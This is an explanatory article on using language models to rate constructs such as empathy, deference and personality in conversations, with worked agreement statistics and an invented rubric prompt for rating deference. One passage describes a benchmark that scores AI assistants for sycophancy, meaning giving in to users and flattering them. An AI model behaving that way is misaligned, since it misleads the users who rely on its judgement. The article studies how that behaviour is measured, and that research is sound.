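# Using large language models to rate social-psychological constructs in dialogue: prompts, definitions, scales and output

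## What it means for a language model to rate a conversation

When a large language model rates a conversation, it takes a transcript and outputs a score for a quality such as empathy, trust or deference. Psychologists call such a quality a construct because people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what the speakers say and do. Rating a counsellor's empathy takes more judgement than counting the question marks in a session, because a reader has to weigh the feelings the counsellor recognised against the cues they missed, and two careful readers may weigh these differently. A model prompted to make this judgement is an LLM rater. Its instructions are called a rubric prompt, and they include the definition of the construct, the scale and the required answer format. Researchers use LLM raters on counselling sessions, classroom talk and conversations between people and AI systems.

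A language model rates a conversation by completing text. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that defines "negative core beliefs" (sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world), presents a piece of personal writing and asks for a yes or a no. The model computes how likely each word is to come next, and the likely next word, yes or no, is the rating. The same procedure can score empathy if the prompt presents a transcript instead of personal writing and asks for a digit from 1 to 4. Anything in the prompt that changes the probabilities can therefore change the score, including wording that would make no difference to a human reader.

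Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, argue that a language model's rating of a conversation is like one answer on a personality questionnaire. It is observable but noisy, and it is of interest only as a sign of something that can't be observed directly. They compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which people read only to learn the temperature. Unlike a thermometer, however, a general-purpose language model wasn't built to track the thing it is used to measure, such as empathy, so researchers need separate evidence that its ratings reflect it.

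### Earlier methods, and what a prompt changes

The oldest way to score constructs in text is to have people do it. Researchers write a codebook of definitions, rules and examples. Coders discuss it until they apply it consistently, score every text independently, and then resolve their differences. This is slow and expensive, coders tire, and their standards drift over the months. Since the General Inquirer, a 1960s computer program, researchers have also counted words from theory-based lists. Counting costs almost nothing, but it treats "I'm sorry you feel that way" as an apology whatever the speaker meant. Researchers later began to use supervised classifiers, which learn from texts that coders have labelled and then sort the rest. Researchers have used them to detect, among other things, the skills of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. Anglin and colleagues note that a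 classifier commonly needs thousands of labelled texts.

A prompted model needs few or no scored examples. It has already learned word meanings, idioms and a good deal of context from its training text, so a researcher can prompt it "zero-shot", without any scored examples, or "few-shot", with a handful. But unlike a classifier, which learns the construct from coders' labels, a prompted model starts with existing associations with the construct's name. Much of the academic literature is behind paywalls, so a technical phrase like "negative core beliefs" may be rare in the training data and may mostly have its everyday sense there. The model will still produce a fluent explanation for each score, even though that explanation may have little to do with how experts use the term.

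The common name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", dates from 2023. In March of that year, *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a method in which GPT-4 scored machine-written summaries and dialogue responses. Its scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and presented the first systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

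### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores remain when the run, the rater or the wording changes. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Simons and colleagues put reliability first, to establish that the scores measure something, and validity second, to find out whether they measure the intended construct.

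An LLM rater can be internally consistent without agreeing with an outside criterion. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 LLM raters to 189 interviews. Each rater combined one of 11 open models with a wording, an answer format and a scoring rule. The criterion was a standard eight-item depression questionnaire that the participants had also filled in. The raters' scores for the eight symptoms were very consistent by one usual measure, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a coefficient of internal consistency whose maximum is 1) of 0.91. But a rater's consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how reliably it scored participants above the questionnaire's cut-off higher than those below it.

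Lin's explanation is that a model can form one global impression and apply it equally to all the symptoms. A rater that marks a tired but healthy person high on all eight symptoms is perfectly consistent but wrong on every one. Consistency did correlate with accuracy when Lin compared configurations of the same model (median correlation 0.51), so it may help in choosing between prompts, but it is not much use in deciding whether to trust the chosen prompt.

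A model can agree with human coders and still not measure the intended construct, because several coders can share the same misunderstanding of it, as Anglin and colleagues point out. Most studies nevertheless compare the model's scores with a human reference, which is often the mean, median or majority of the human scores for the same texts. Simons and colleagues advise against calling these human scores the truth. They hold that a good measure should correlate with them, much as a good measure of extraversion should predict how a person's friends describe them.

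### Counting agreement between two raters

The measured agreement between a model and its human reference depends a good deal on which statistic the researchers compute, and common statistics can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trained human and an LLM rater each score the counsellor's empathy in 20 transcripts, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Each cell shows the number of transcripts.

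| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 1** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Human 2** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Human 3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Human 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on the diagonal, where both raters gave the same score: 14 of 20, or 70%.

Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa takes that share out:

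$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters had used each score as often as they did, but independently of each other. $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each score and adding up the products. In the table, each rater gave each score a quarter of the time, so by chance both would give a 1 in a sixteenth of the transcripts, and likewise for 2, 3 and 4. That makes $p_e$ = 4/16 = 0.25, and κ = (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are possible.

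Correcting for chance agreement matters most when readers compare studies. *Rating Roulette* (2025) repeats an old point from the literature on human annotation, that uncorrected agreement figures from different studies are not comparable because raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Two raters who guess at random, with every option equally likely, will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time on a four-point scale.

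*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Raw agreement was higher than kappa by roughly 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label in 84.9% of cases and had a kappa of 0.51. Chance alone probably does not explain a gap that wide. If three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were used equally often, chance agreement $p_e$ would be about a third, and 84.9% would correspond to a kappa near 0.77. Norman and colleagues also leave out the items that humans called a tie when they compute raw agreement, which likely inflates that figure further and makes it even less informative on its own.

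Plain kappa has a weakness on ordered scales, in that a 1 against a 4 counts no worse than a 3 against a 4. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, give the standard definition, here in slightly different letters:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

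$O_{ij}$ is the number of transcripts that the human scored $i$ and the model scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, which is the total for row $i$ times the total for column $j$, divided by the number of transcripts. $\ell$ is the number of points on the scale. On a four-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/9, a two-point disagreement 4/9 and a three-point disagreement 1.

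In the example, all six disagreements are by one point, so the numerator is 6 × 1/9 = 0.67. Chance alone would put 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 transcripts in each cell. Six cells lie one point off the diagonal, four lie two points off and two lie three points off, so the denominator is 1.25 × (6 × 1/9 + 4 × 4/9 + 2 × 1) = 5.56. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.67/5.56 = 0.88.

The same 20 pairs of scores give 70% agreement, a plain kappa of 0.60 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88. Linear weights, which grow with the distance between scores instead of its square, would give a weighted kappa of 0.76, so readers of a paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights can't tell which it used. The 0.88 is high because the disagreements are small. The 14 matches and all the totals could stay the same while two of the six disagreements spanned the whole scale, with one transcript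 scored 1 by the human and 4 by the model, and another scored 4 by the human and 1 by the model. Plain kappa would still be 0.60, but quadratic weighted kappa would drop to 0.56.

Using squared distances also treats the steps of the scale as equal. The step from no empathy to a little may well be larger than the step from a good deal to a lot, and the formula can't represent that difference. Vaughn and Justice mention this objection but set it aside.

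Both kappas can be low despite high agreement when nearly every text gets the same score. Suppose two raters both give a 3 to 18 of 20 transcripts, and each gives a 4 to a different one of the remaining two and a 3 to the other. They agree on 90% of the transcripts. But each rater used 3 for 95% of them, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is −0.05. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports it for several five-point ratings where both annotators gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. The problem did not arise on the two dimensions where scores varied appreciably (kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights for legal language). Ratings of professional counsellors could easily cluster in the same way, and a low kappa is hard to interpret without the distribution of scores.

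These forms of kappa compare two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha handles any number. Alpha equals 1 − $D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same text and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, such as same-or-different for labels or squared difference for numbers. With squared differences, alpha for the table above is again 0.88. *Rating Roulette* prefers alpha for LLM judges because it allows missing scores and can treat five runs of one model over the same transcripts as five raters.

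### A perfect correlation with every score a point too high

Many papers report Pearson's correlation, $r$, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It equals 1 whenever the scores fall exactly on a rising line, even if the two raters never give the same score. Suppose the human scores six conversations 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the model scores them 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. The correlation is 1, but the model's scores are all one point too high. A supervisor who follows up every conversation scored 3 or more would follow up two conversations using the human's scores and four using the model's.

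The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, comes in a version that registers the shift. Its starting point is a simple account of where a score comes from: the general average, plus how far this conversation differs from the average, plus how lenient or strict this rater is, plus noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define the absolute-agreement ICC as the variance between the things rated, divided by the sum of that variance, the variance between raters and the noise. The usual estimate from a table of $n$ conversations and $k$ raters is:

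$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{V_I}{V_I + V_R + V_E}, \qquad V_I = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{k}, \quad V_R = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n}, \quad V_E = MS_E$$

$V_I$ estimates the variance between conversations, $V_R$ the variance between raters and $V_E$ the noise. The A stands for agreement, and the 1 means the figure describes a single rater's scores, not an average over several raters. $MS_I$, the mean square for items, is $k$ times the variance of the conversations' average scores. $MS_R$ is $n$ times the variance of the raters' average scores. $MS_E$ is the mean square of the residuals after accounting for the conversation and rater averages.

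For the six conversations the averages are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 0.8, so $MS_I$ = 1.6. The raters' averages are 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.5, so $MS_R$ = 3. Nothing remains, so $MS_E$ = 0. That makes $V_I$ = 1.6/2 = 0.8, $V_R$ = 3/6 = 0.5 and $V_E$ = 0, and the result is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. A second version, the consistency ICC or ICC(C,1), omits the term for raters from the denominator and gives 1.00. These are all the statistics for the six pairs of scores:

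| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC(C,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC(A,1), absolute agreement | 0.62 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Percentage agreement | 0% |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions of the ICC when raters are biased, because a consistency value well above the agreement value is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others. Quadratic weighted kappa has a similar structure. Vaughn and Justice's algebra implies that it equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference of their means. When the two raters have the same mean and the same spread, it equals Pearson's $r$. A constant offset between the raters increases the denominator but does not change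 the numerator.

Constant offsets are common enough that several groups now check for them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ICC(A,1) instead of Pearson's $r$ because a correlation reflects relative ranking and ignores shifts in calibration. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the errors and the agreement on pass or fail alongside its correlations, since a judge that is too strict by the same amount on every answer can correlate highly with human graders and still fail candidates whom the graders would pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 and then a kappa close to what human raters reach with one another. The model in the six-conversation example would pass the first test and fail the second.

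In Lin's interviews, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants about equally well in their typical configurations. Out of 100 people like those in the sample, about 30 would score above the questionnaire's cut-off, but Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of those 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. An error that shifts every score equally may do no harm in a study that only tests whether empathy rises with a therapist's training, but a clinic that uses a cut-off has to account for it.

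Papers also use different names for the same coefficient; ICC(2,1) is an older name for ICC(A,1). *Stable Personas* (2026) uses the older name to report how closely three models agreed when rating signs of ADHD across 3,473 conversations. The coefficient was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.95. The interval is wide for so many conversations, probably because three raters are too few to show how much raters in general differ. The paper warns that the models may agree because they share biases.

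*Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to psychometrics, assigns the ICC to continuous scores, weighted kappa to ordered categories and plain kappa to unordered ones. It cites 0.70 as a common standard of sufficiency for the first two, but one threshold doesn't suit every dataset or construct. The variance between conversations is in the numerator of the ICC, so a rater with the same errors will get a lower ICC on a set of similar conversations than on a varied one. How well people agree also depends on the construct. In a collection of Reddit posts used by Anglin and colleagues, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 for gratitude and 0.14 for nervousness. An LLM rater with a kappa of 0.5 against human labels would agree with people less than they agreed with each other on gratitude, but more on nervousness.

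## A complete rating prompt, from transcript to score

Below are a complete rubric prompt and a conversation to rate with it, both invented. The construct is deference, meaning how far one speaker replaces their own judgement with the other's. The speaker to rate is Maya, who is talking to an AI assistant about a job offer.

| Turn | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | I've been offered a job in Leeds. It pays more, but I'd have to leave my choir, and I'm leaning towards staying. |
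| 2 | Assistant | I would take it. A choir is easier to replace than a salary. |
| 3 | Maya | That makes sense. I'll accept the offer. |
| 4 | Assistant | Good. Ask to start in March, so that you have time to move. |
| 5 | Maya | No, February suits me better. My lease ends on 31 January. |
| 6 | Assistant | Then February. Should your email to them be formal or friendly? |
| 7 | Maya | You know better than I do how these should sound. You pick. |
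| 8 | Assistant | Formal, then. I'll draft it. |

Turn 7 looks like deference and turn 5 looks like the opposite. Turn 3 is harder to call.

### The prompt

```
TASK
Read the conversation below and rate how far Maya defers to the
assistant over the conversation as a whole. Do not rate the assistant.

DEFINITION
Deference is how far a speaker replaces their own judgement with the other speaker's. A speaker shows deference by saying the other knows better or by leaving a decision to the other.

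WHAT DOES NOT COUNT
- politeness, thanks or praise
- asking for facts or for an opinion
- asking the other to carry out a decision the speaker has made
- telling an AI system to act as an expert

LEVELS
0  The speaker does not defer.
1  The speaker defers only on minor matters.
2  The speaker defers on the main decision but decides something
   else alone.
3  The speaker defers on the main decision and decides nothing alone.
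The main decision is the one the speaker came to discuss.

EXAMPLES
Tom asks which of two paints lasts longer, thanks the assistant for
"a brilliant answer", and buys the other paint because he likes the
colour. Score: 0
Ana asks whether to tell her sister about a debt. She writes, "You're
wiser than I am. I'll do whatever you say", and settles nothing
herself. Score: 3

TRANSCRIPT
[the eight turns, one per line, each with its number and speaker]

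ANSWER
Return only JSON in the form below. Copy Maya's words exactly. If the
score is 0, leave the list of quotes empty.
{
  "rationale": "<one or two sentences>",
  "quotes": [{"turn": <number>, "text": "<exact words>"}],
  "score": <0, 1, 2 or 3>
}
```

The task specifies whose behaviour to rate. Without it, a model could equally rate the assistant, which gives way to Maya over the start date in turn 6.

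The definition keeps the model from using the everyday sense of deference, which includes respectful manners, and rating Maya's tone. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification in political science, GPT-5.5 drafted definitions of at most ten words from published articles. The definition in Maya's prompt couldn't meet that limit. A shorter version would lose the second sentence, which determines how turn 3 is rated.

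The definition doesn't imply that deference is bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, points out that children appropriately defer to their parents. It counts deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions at odds with the person's own values. A score of 3 would mean that Maya deferred a great deal, whether or not this harmed her.

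The list of what doesn't count rules out near misses, which resemble deference but belong to another construct or to none. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a model drafts a codebook from sample transcripts and has to give every code a label, a definition, what to include, what to exclude and a short example. Codes whose instances can be ordered also need three to seven named levels. The last exclusion in Maya's prompt, which follows Sharma and colleagues, covers openings like "you are an expert lawyer". People often use these to get a better answer, not to defer to anyone.

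The levels turn the evidence into a number, but they also need a rule for combining several turns into one score, and researchers choose different rules. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) rates AI assistants for sycophancy, which includes giving in to users and flattering them. The score reflects the assistant's worst turn, even if the assistant hedges later. Sharma and colleagues tell the model to consider mainly how often the behaviour occurs and how much is at stake. In Maya's prompt, the importance of the decision comes first, and a show of independence, like the one in turn 5, can lower a 3 only to a 2.

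The scored examples show how the levels apply to particular cases. Here they illustrate only the two ends of the scale, so the model must rely on the descriptions alone for a 1 or a 2. Examples can also contradict the levels they illustrate. In the prompt that Sharma and colleagues used, one example of "mild" is a user who completely trusts the AI's judgement about ADHD, but the note beside it places the case above mild, so a rater could follow either the label or the note.

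Turn numbers and speaker labels let a program look up each quote and identify who said it, and the JSON template lets the program read the answer automatically. The rationale comes before the score because a model generates its answer from left to right, so the words of the rationale affect the probabilities of the possible scores. A rationale written after the score can only justify it. *RankJudge* (2026), in which models compare two conversations, also puts the analysis before the verdict.

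### The answer and the checks

A model might return this:

```
{
  "rationale": "Maya says the assistant knows better and lets it choose
    the tone of the email, which is a minor matter. She accepts the job
    and sets the start date herself.",
  "quotes": [
    {"turn": 7,
     "text": "You know better than I do how these should sound."}
  ],
  "score": 1
}
```

(The line breaks inside the rationale are only there to fit the page; a strict JSON reader would reject them.)

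A program first tries to read, or parse, the answer as JSON. Parsing fails if the model puts a sentence before the opening brace or reaches its length limit before the closing one. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) prints a prompt for rating sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy that includes a warning that the system will cut off long answers, which will then fail to parse. Next the program checks that the score is a whole number from 0 to 3, so 4, 1.5 and "slight" all fail.

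Then it searches for each quote in the turn that the model named. An exact search is simple but strict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which deals with quotes from clinical guidelines, adds two looser forms of matching. One ignores capitals, extra spaces and the style of dashes and quotation marks. The other accepts an ellipsis, provided that at least two fragments of ten or more characters occur in the source in the right order. Applied to Maya's conversation, the rules give these results:

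| Quote in the answer | Turn named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You know better than I do how these should sound. | 7 | Passes |
| you know better than I do | 7 | Fails the exact search because of the small "y"; passes the looser one |
| You know better than I do … You pick. | 7 | Fails both |
| Maya lets the assistant choose the tone. | 7 | Fails both: a paraphrase |
| You know better than I do how these should sound. | 5 | Fails both: wrong turn |
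| Then February. | 6 | Passes both, but the assistant said it |

The third quote is genuine, but it fails because "You pick." has only nine characters, which leaves just one fragment long enough to count. A ten-character minimum probably suits clinical guidelines better than chat, where people say important things in two words.

Models sometimes paraphrase when they should quote. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the interview excerpts that people and models chose to illustrate themes. For one version of GPT-4o, which had a knowledge base, 27% of the excerpts were interpretive summaries instead of direct quotes. Another 1% contained only the interviewer's speech, which is the same kind of error as quoting "Then February" as evidence about Maya.

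The researchers also have to decide what happens when the judge's output fails a check. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants with simulated users, uses code to check that quotes are exact and come from the right turn and speaker. If the output fails, the judge gets one retry. If that fails too, the program records the judgement as missing rather than filling in a value. In Maya's case, filling in a 0 would be a serious mistake, because 0 means that she didn't defer.

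None of these checks tests whether a quote supports the score. If the model gave "No, February suits me better" from turn 5 as its evidence of deference, the answer would pass them all. A person or another model still has to compare the quote with the definition.

### "That makes sense. I'll accept the offer."

Maya began the conversation leaning towards staying, but changed her mind after the assistant replied with two short sentences. The transcript supports two readings. She may have given up her view at the first push, with no reason of her own, or she may have used her judgement and accepted an argument she found good.

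Under the printed definition, deference "shows when the speaker says that the other knows better, or leaves a decision to the other". Maya does neither in turn 3, where she announces a decision, so that turn doesn't count. The only remaining deference is in turn 7 and concerns a minor matter, so the score is 1.

Suppose the researcher had instead written the second sentence as "It shows when the speaker leaves a decision to the other, or takes up the other's recommendation without giving a reason of their own." Turn 3 would then count, and it concerns the main decision. Maya still sets the start date herself, so the score would be 2. The exclusions, levels and examples would be the same, and an answer quoting turn 3 would pass the same checks, so the output would not show which wording was better.

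| Second sentence of the definition | Turns that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the other knows better, or leaves a decision to the other | 7 | 1 |
| Leaves a decision to the other, or takes up a recommendation without a reason of their own | 3 and 7 | 2 |

Sharma and colleagues faced nearly the same case. One of their constructs, "authority projection", means placing the AI above oneself, and they also rate it from 0 to 3. Their test is whether the user's statement could be rephrased as "your judgment supersedes mine". They don't count "That makes sense, I'll try it", because it shows agreement without elevating the AI. They count "You know better than me about nutrition, I'll follow your advice" as mild, so they would probably also give Maya's turn 7 a 1. They treat repeatedly carrying out the AI's suggestions without ever placing it above oneself as a different construct, the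 delegation of action. On their account, the alternative wording of Maya's definition would mix two constructs in one score.

There is still a case for the alternative, because a prompt that relies on explicit statements will miss a person who hands over every important decision in their life without once saying "you know better". The narrower wording, however, requires raters to infer less about what Maya was thinking. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest a third way to distinguish the cases, although they apply it to the assistant's behaviour. They treat a change of position as a failure if it follows mere insistence, and as correct if it follows new facts or reasoning. For Maya, a rater would have to decide whether "a choir is easier to replace than a salary" was a new reason. She already knew about the salary and the choir, but perhaps she hadn't compared them in that way.

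A decision about one phrase can affect many scores. Sharma and colleagues used a screening model to remove most of their roughly 1.5 million conversations, then applied their full prompts to the remaining 110,233.

### The layout of two published prompts

Two published prompts for rating personality have very different layouts. Both cover the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, rated how these traits came across in ten-turn dialogues between two AI agents, using a prompt that fits on a page. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with a model. A separate model then scored each person from all 20 transcripts at once, using a prompt several times as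 long.

| | Maya's prompt | Nagao and colleagues | Matšenas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructs | One | Five | Five |
| Definition | Two sentences | Three or four words or phrases per trait | A sentence, six facets and a list of cues per trait |
| Near misses | Four exclusions | None listed | None listed |
| Scale | 0 to 3, each level described | 1 to 5, from "very low" to "very high" | 0 to 120, in three described bands |
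| Scored examples | Two | None | None |
| Unclear evidence | No rule | Score 3 and say so | Mark confidence as low and score 50 to 70 |
| Order of the answer | Rationale, quotes, score | Score, reason | Score, confidence, evidence, reasoning |
| Place of the transcript | Before the answer format | Last | Last |

The longer prompt gives the model far more to look for, but its scale is loosely defined. Matšenas and colleagues use the same three band descriptions for all five traits, with phrases such as "strong, consistent evidence". The description of the middle band, 41 to 80, doesn't distinguish a 45 from a 75. Maya's scale has only four points, but a rater who gives a 2 can name the decision that led to that score.

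The prompts also handle missing evidence differently. Nagao and colleagues use a 3 both for a moderate amount of the trait and for evidence too weak to judge, and the two can't be separated once someone averages the scores. Matšenas and colleagues also give unclear cases a middle score, but their confidence field marks them. Maya's prompt has a similar fault, because it would give a 0 both to a conversation about the boiling point of water and to one in which the speaker resisted advice at every turn. That is fine for measuring how much deference occurred, but it would mislead anyone using the scores to describe how deferential people are.

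Nagao and colleagues ask for a reason, and Matšenas and colleagues ask for up to three "brief behavioral indicators" per trait, but neither prompt requires the speaker's exact words. The prompt in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* forbids verbatim quotes and requires a one-sentence description instead. A program can parse such answers and check the range of the scores, but it can't look up a paraphrase in the transcript. Anyone who doubted a score would have to reread the whole dialogue, or all 20 conversations if the score was for one of the 33 participants.

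## Defining the construct in the prompt

Changing one sentence of the definition in Maya's prompt moved her score from 1 to 2. Turning a theory into a prompt involves many such choices. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) sorts prompts by how fully the researcher has defined the concept. The barest prompts only name it, for instance by asking whether a post is offensive. Others add a dictionary-style definition. The fullest specify what the term means in the study and list what to include and exclude. For example, one prompt for "ingroup solidarity" among American partisans counts warm words about political allies but not about people outside politics.

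### From theory to instructions

The researcher first has to decide which words in a transcript would reveal the construct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, did this for the working alliance, the agreement and bond between a counsellor and a client. Their guidelines describe one item, mutual trust, through behaviour that a reader can find in a text-only session. A client at the low end avoids critical issues or openly expresses distrust, while one at the high end shares deeply private matters and takes up the counsellor's suggestions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends pairing such cues with counter-examples.

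A single cue is rarely enough to identify a construct. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) splits a construct into separate yes-or-no questions. For "care", a category in moral foundations theory, the questions are whether the text mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes an evaluative stance towards the suffering. A clinical report of an injury meets the first criterion but not the last, so a rater who looks only at vocabulary will wrongly label it as care. In a codebook, questions that identify the construct become inclusion rules, and questions that rule out similar constructs become exclusion rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also includes rules for "tricky cases" that the inclusion and exclusion rules don't settle.

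Researchers often start from a codebook written for human coders. *Introducing HALC* (2025) advises them to check it for definitions, instructions, examples and codes, and to write any that are missing. The codebook may also leave out habits that the coders never wrote down. While reading their training texts, Anglin and colleagues noticed that coders did not count a negative belief the writer had since given up, so they added this as a candidate rule.

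The prompt also needs a rule for missing evidence. One of Anglin and colleagues' candidate rules for gratitude is to answer no when in doubt about whether the person is truly grateful. Li and colleagues instead give a 3 out of 5 when a session contains no evidence either way. This avoids scoring a lack of evidence as a bad relationship, but on some items a 3 also covers evenly balanced evidence, so it is as ambiguous as the middle score in Nagao and colleagues' personality prompt. A separate "can't tell" answer would avoid this ambiguity. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises checking that the data contain the necessary signals before writing any prompt.

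*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete one. If a codebook doesn't specify whether a strike is a protest, even an expert who applies it perfectly can produce wrong labels. A more accurate model will make the labels less variable, but it won't remove that bias. Turn 3 of Maya's conversation has this problem, since a model can't determine from the transcript which sense of deference the researcher meant.

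### What the name brings with it

When a prompt gives only a construct's name, the model interprets it using its existing associations with that name. This is riskiest when specialists use ordinary words in a narrow sense. In research on teams, "psychological safety" means that members feel able to speak up, admit mistakes and disagree without being punished. A model relying on the everyday sense of the words could give a high score to a calm, friendly meeting in which nobody dared to object. Specialists also disagree about definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) points out that a label such as "protest" can have several written definitions, and that mixing them up can distort later analyses.

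Adding a definition doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching each definition in a codebook to the wrong label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under "rally", so a model that followed the prompt would label marches as rallies. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definition in 11% of cases and kept to the original label in 56%. On party manifestos, with 49 policy categories, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of its other answers matched neither. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, tested on a smaller sample of protest reports, followed the reassigned definition in 24.5% of cases and kept to the original label in 57%. These results show that a model can get the right answer without using the definition. However, both are open models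 working on political texts, and the test is harsher than ordinary prompting because the definition contradicts the plain meaning of the label.

Definitions seem to matter more for specialised labels. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, 2025) also swapped definitions between labels, and measured performance with a correlation coefficient on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the swaps lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.74. When it sorted mental-health posts by the aspect of wellbeing they concerned, its score fell by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17. This is mildly encouraging for psychological constructs, although GPT-4 scored poorly on the wellbeing task even before the swap.

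A researcher can also ask the model to define the construct. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close each explanation was to the definitions behind six datasets. Models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset). Further prompting with definitions, examples or automatic refinement corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the construct's name. Supplying a definition from the wrong dataset changed the labels but did not lower the models' stated confidence, so high confidence does not show that a model is using the right concept.

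Replacing a construct's specialist name with plainer words doesn't reliably help. Anglin and colleagues found that "negative core beliefs" worked better than "negative assumptions" or "general negative beliefs", and that "meaning making" worked better than "positive benefit" or "reappraisal".

### Precision, recall and F1

To compare definitions, researchers need a measure of how well the resulting labels match human ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that people and a model each decide whether 100 texts express a negative core belief:

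| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: yes** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Human: no** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that the human coders agree with, here 20 of 30, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the human yes answers that the model finds, here 20 of 25, or 0.80. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

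In the example, F1 is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. It also ignores the 65 texts that both the model and the human labeled "no", which makes it useful for rare constructs. A model that labeled every text "no" would match the human label on 75% of the texts in the example without finding any negative core beliefs.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the purpose. A clinic looking for clients who need a follow-up call would probably accept some false alarms to avoid missing anyone. F1 also needs yes-or-no labels, so a researcher using it on Maya's four-point scale would first have to choose a cut-off, such as counting a 2 or a 3 as deference.

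### Fifty prompts for each construct

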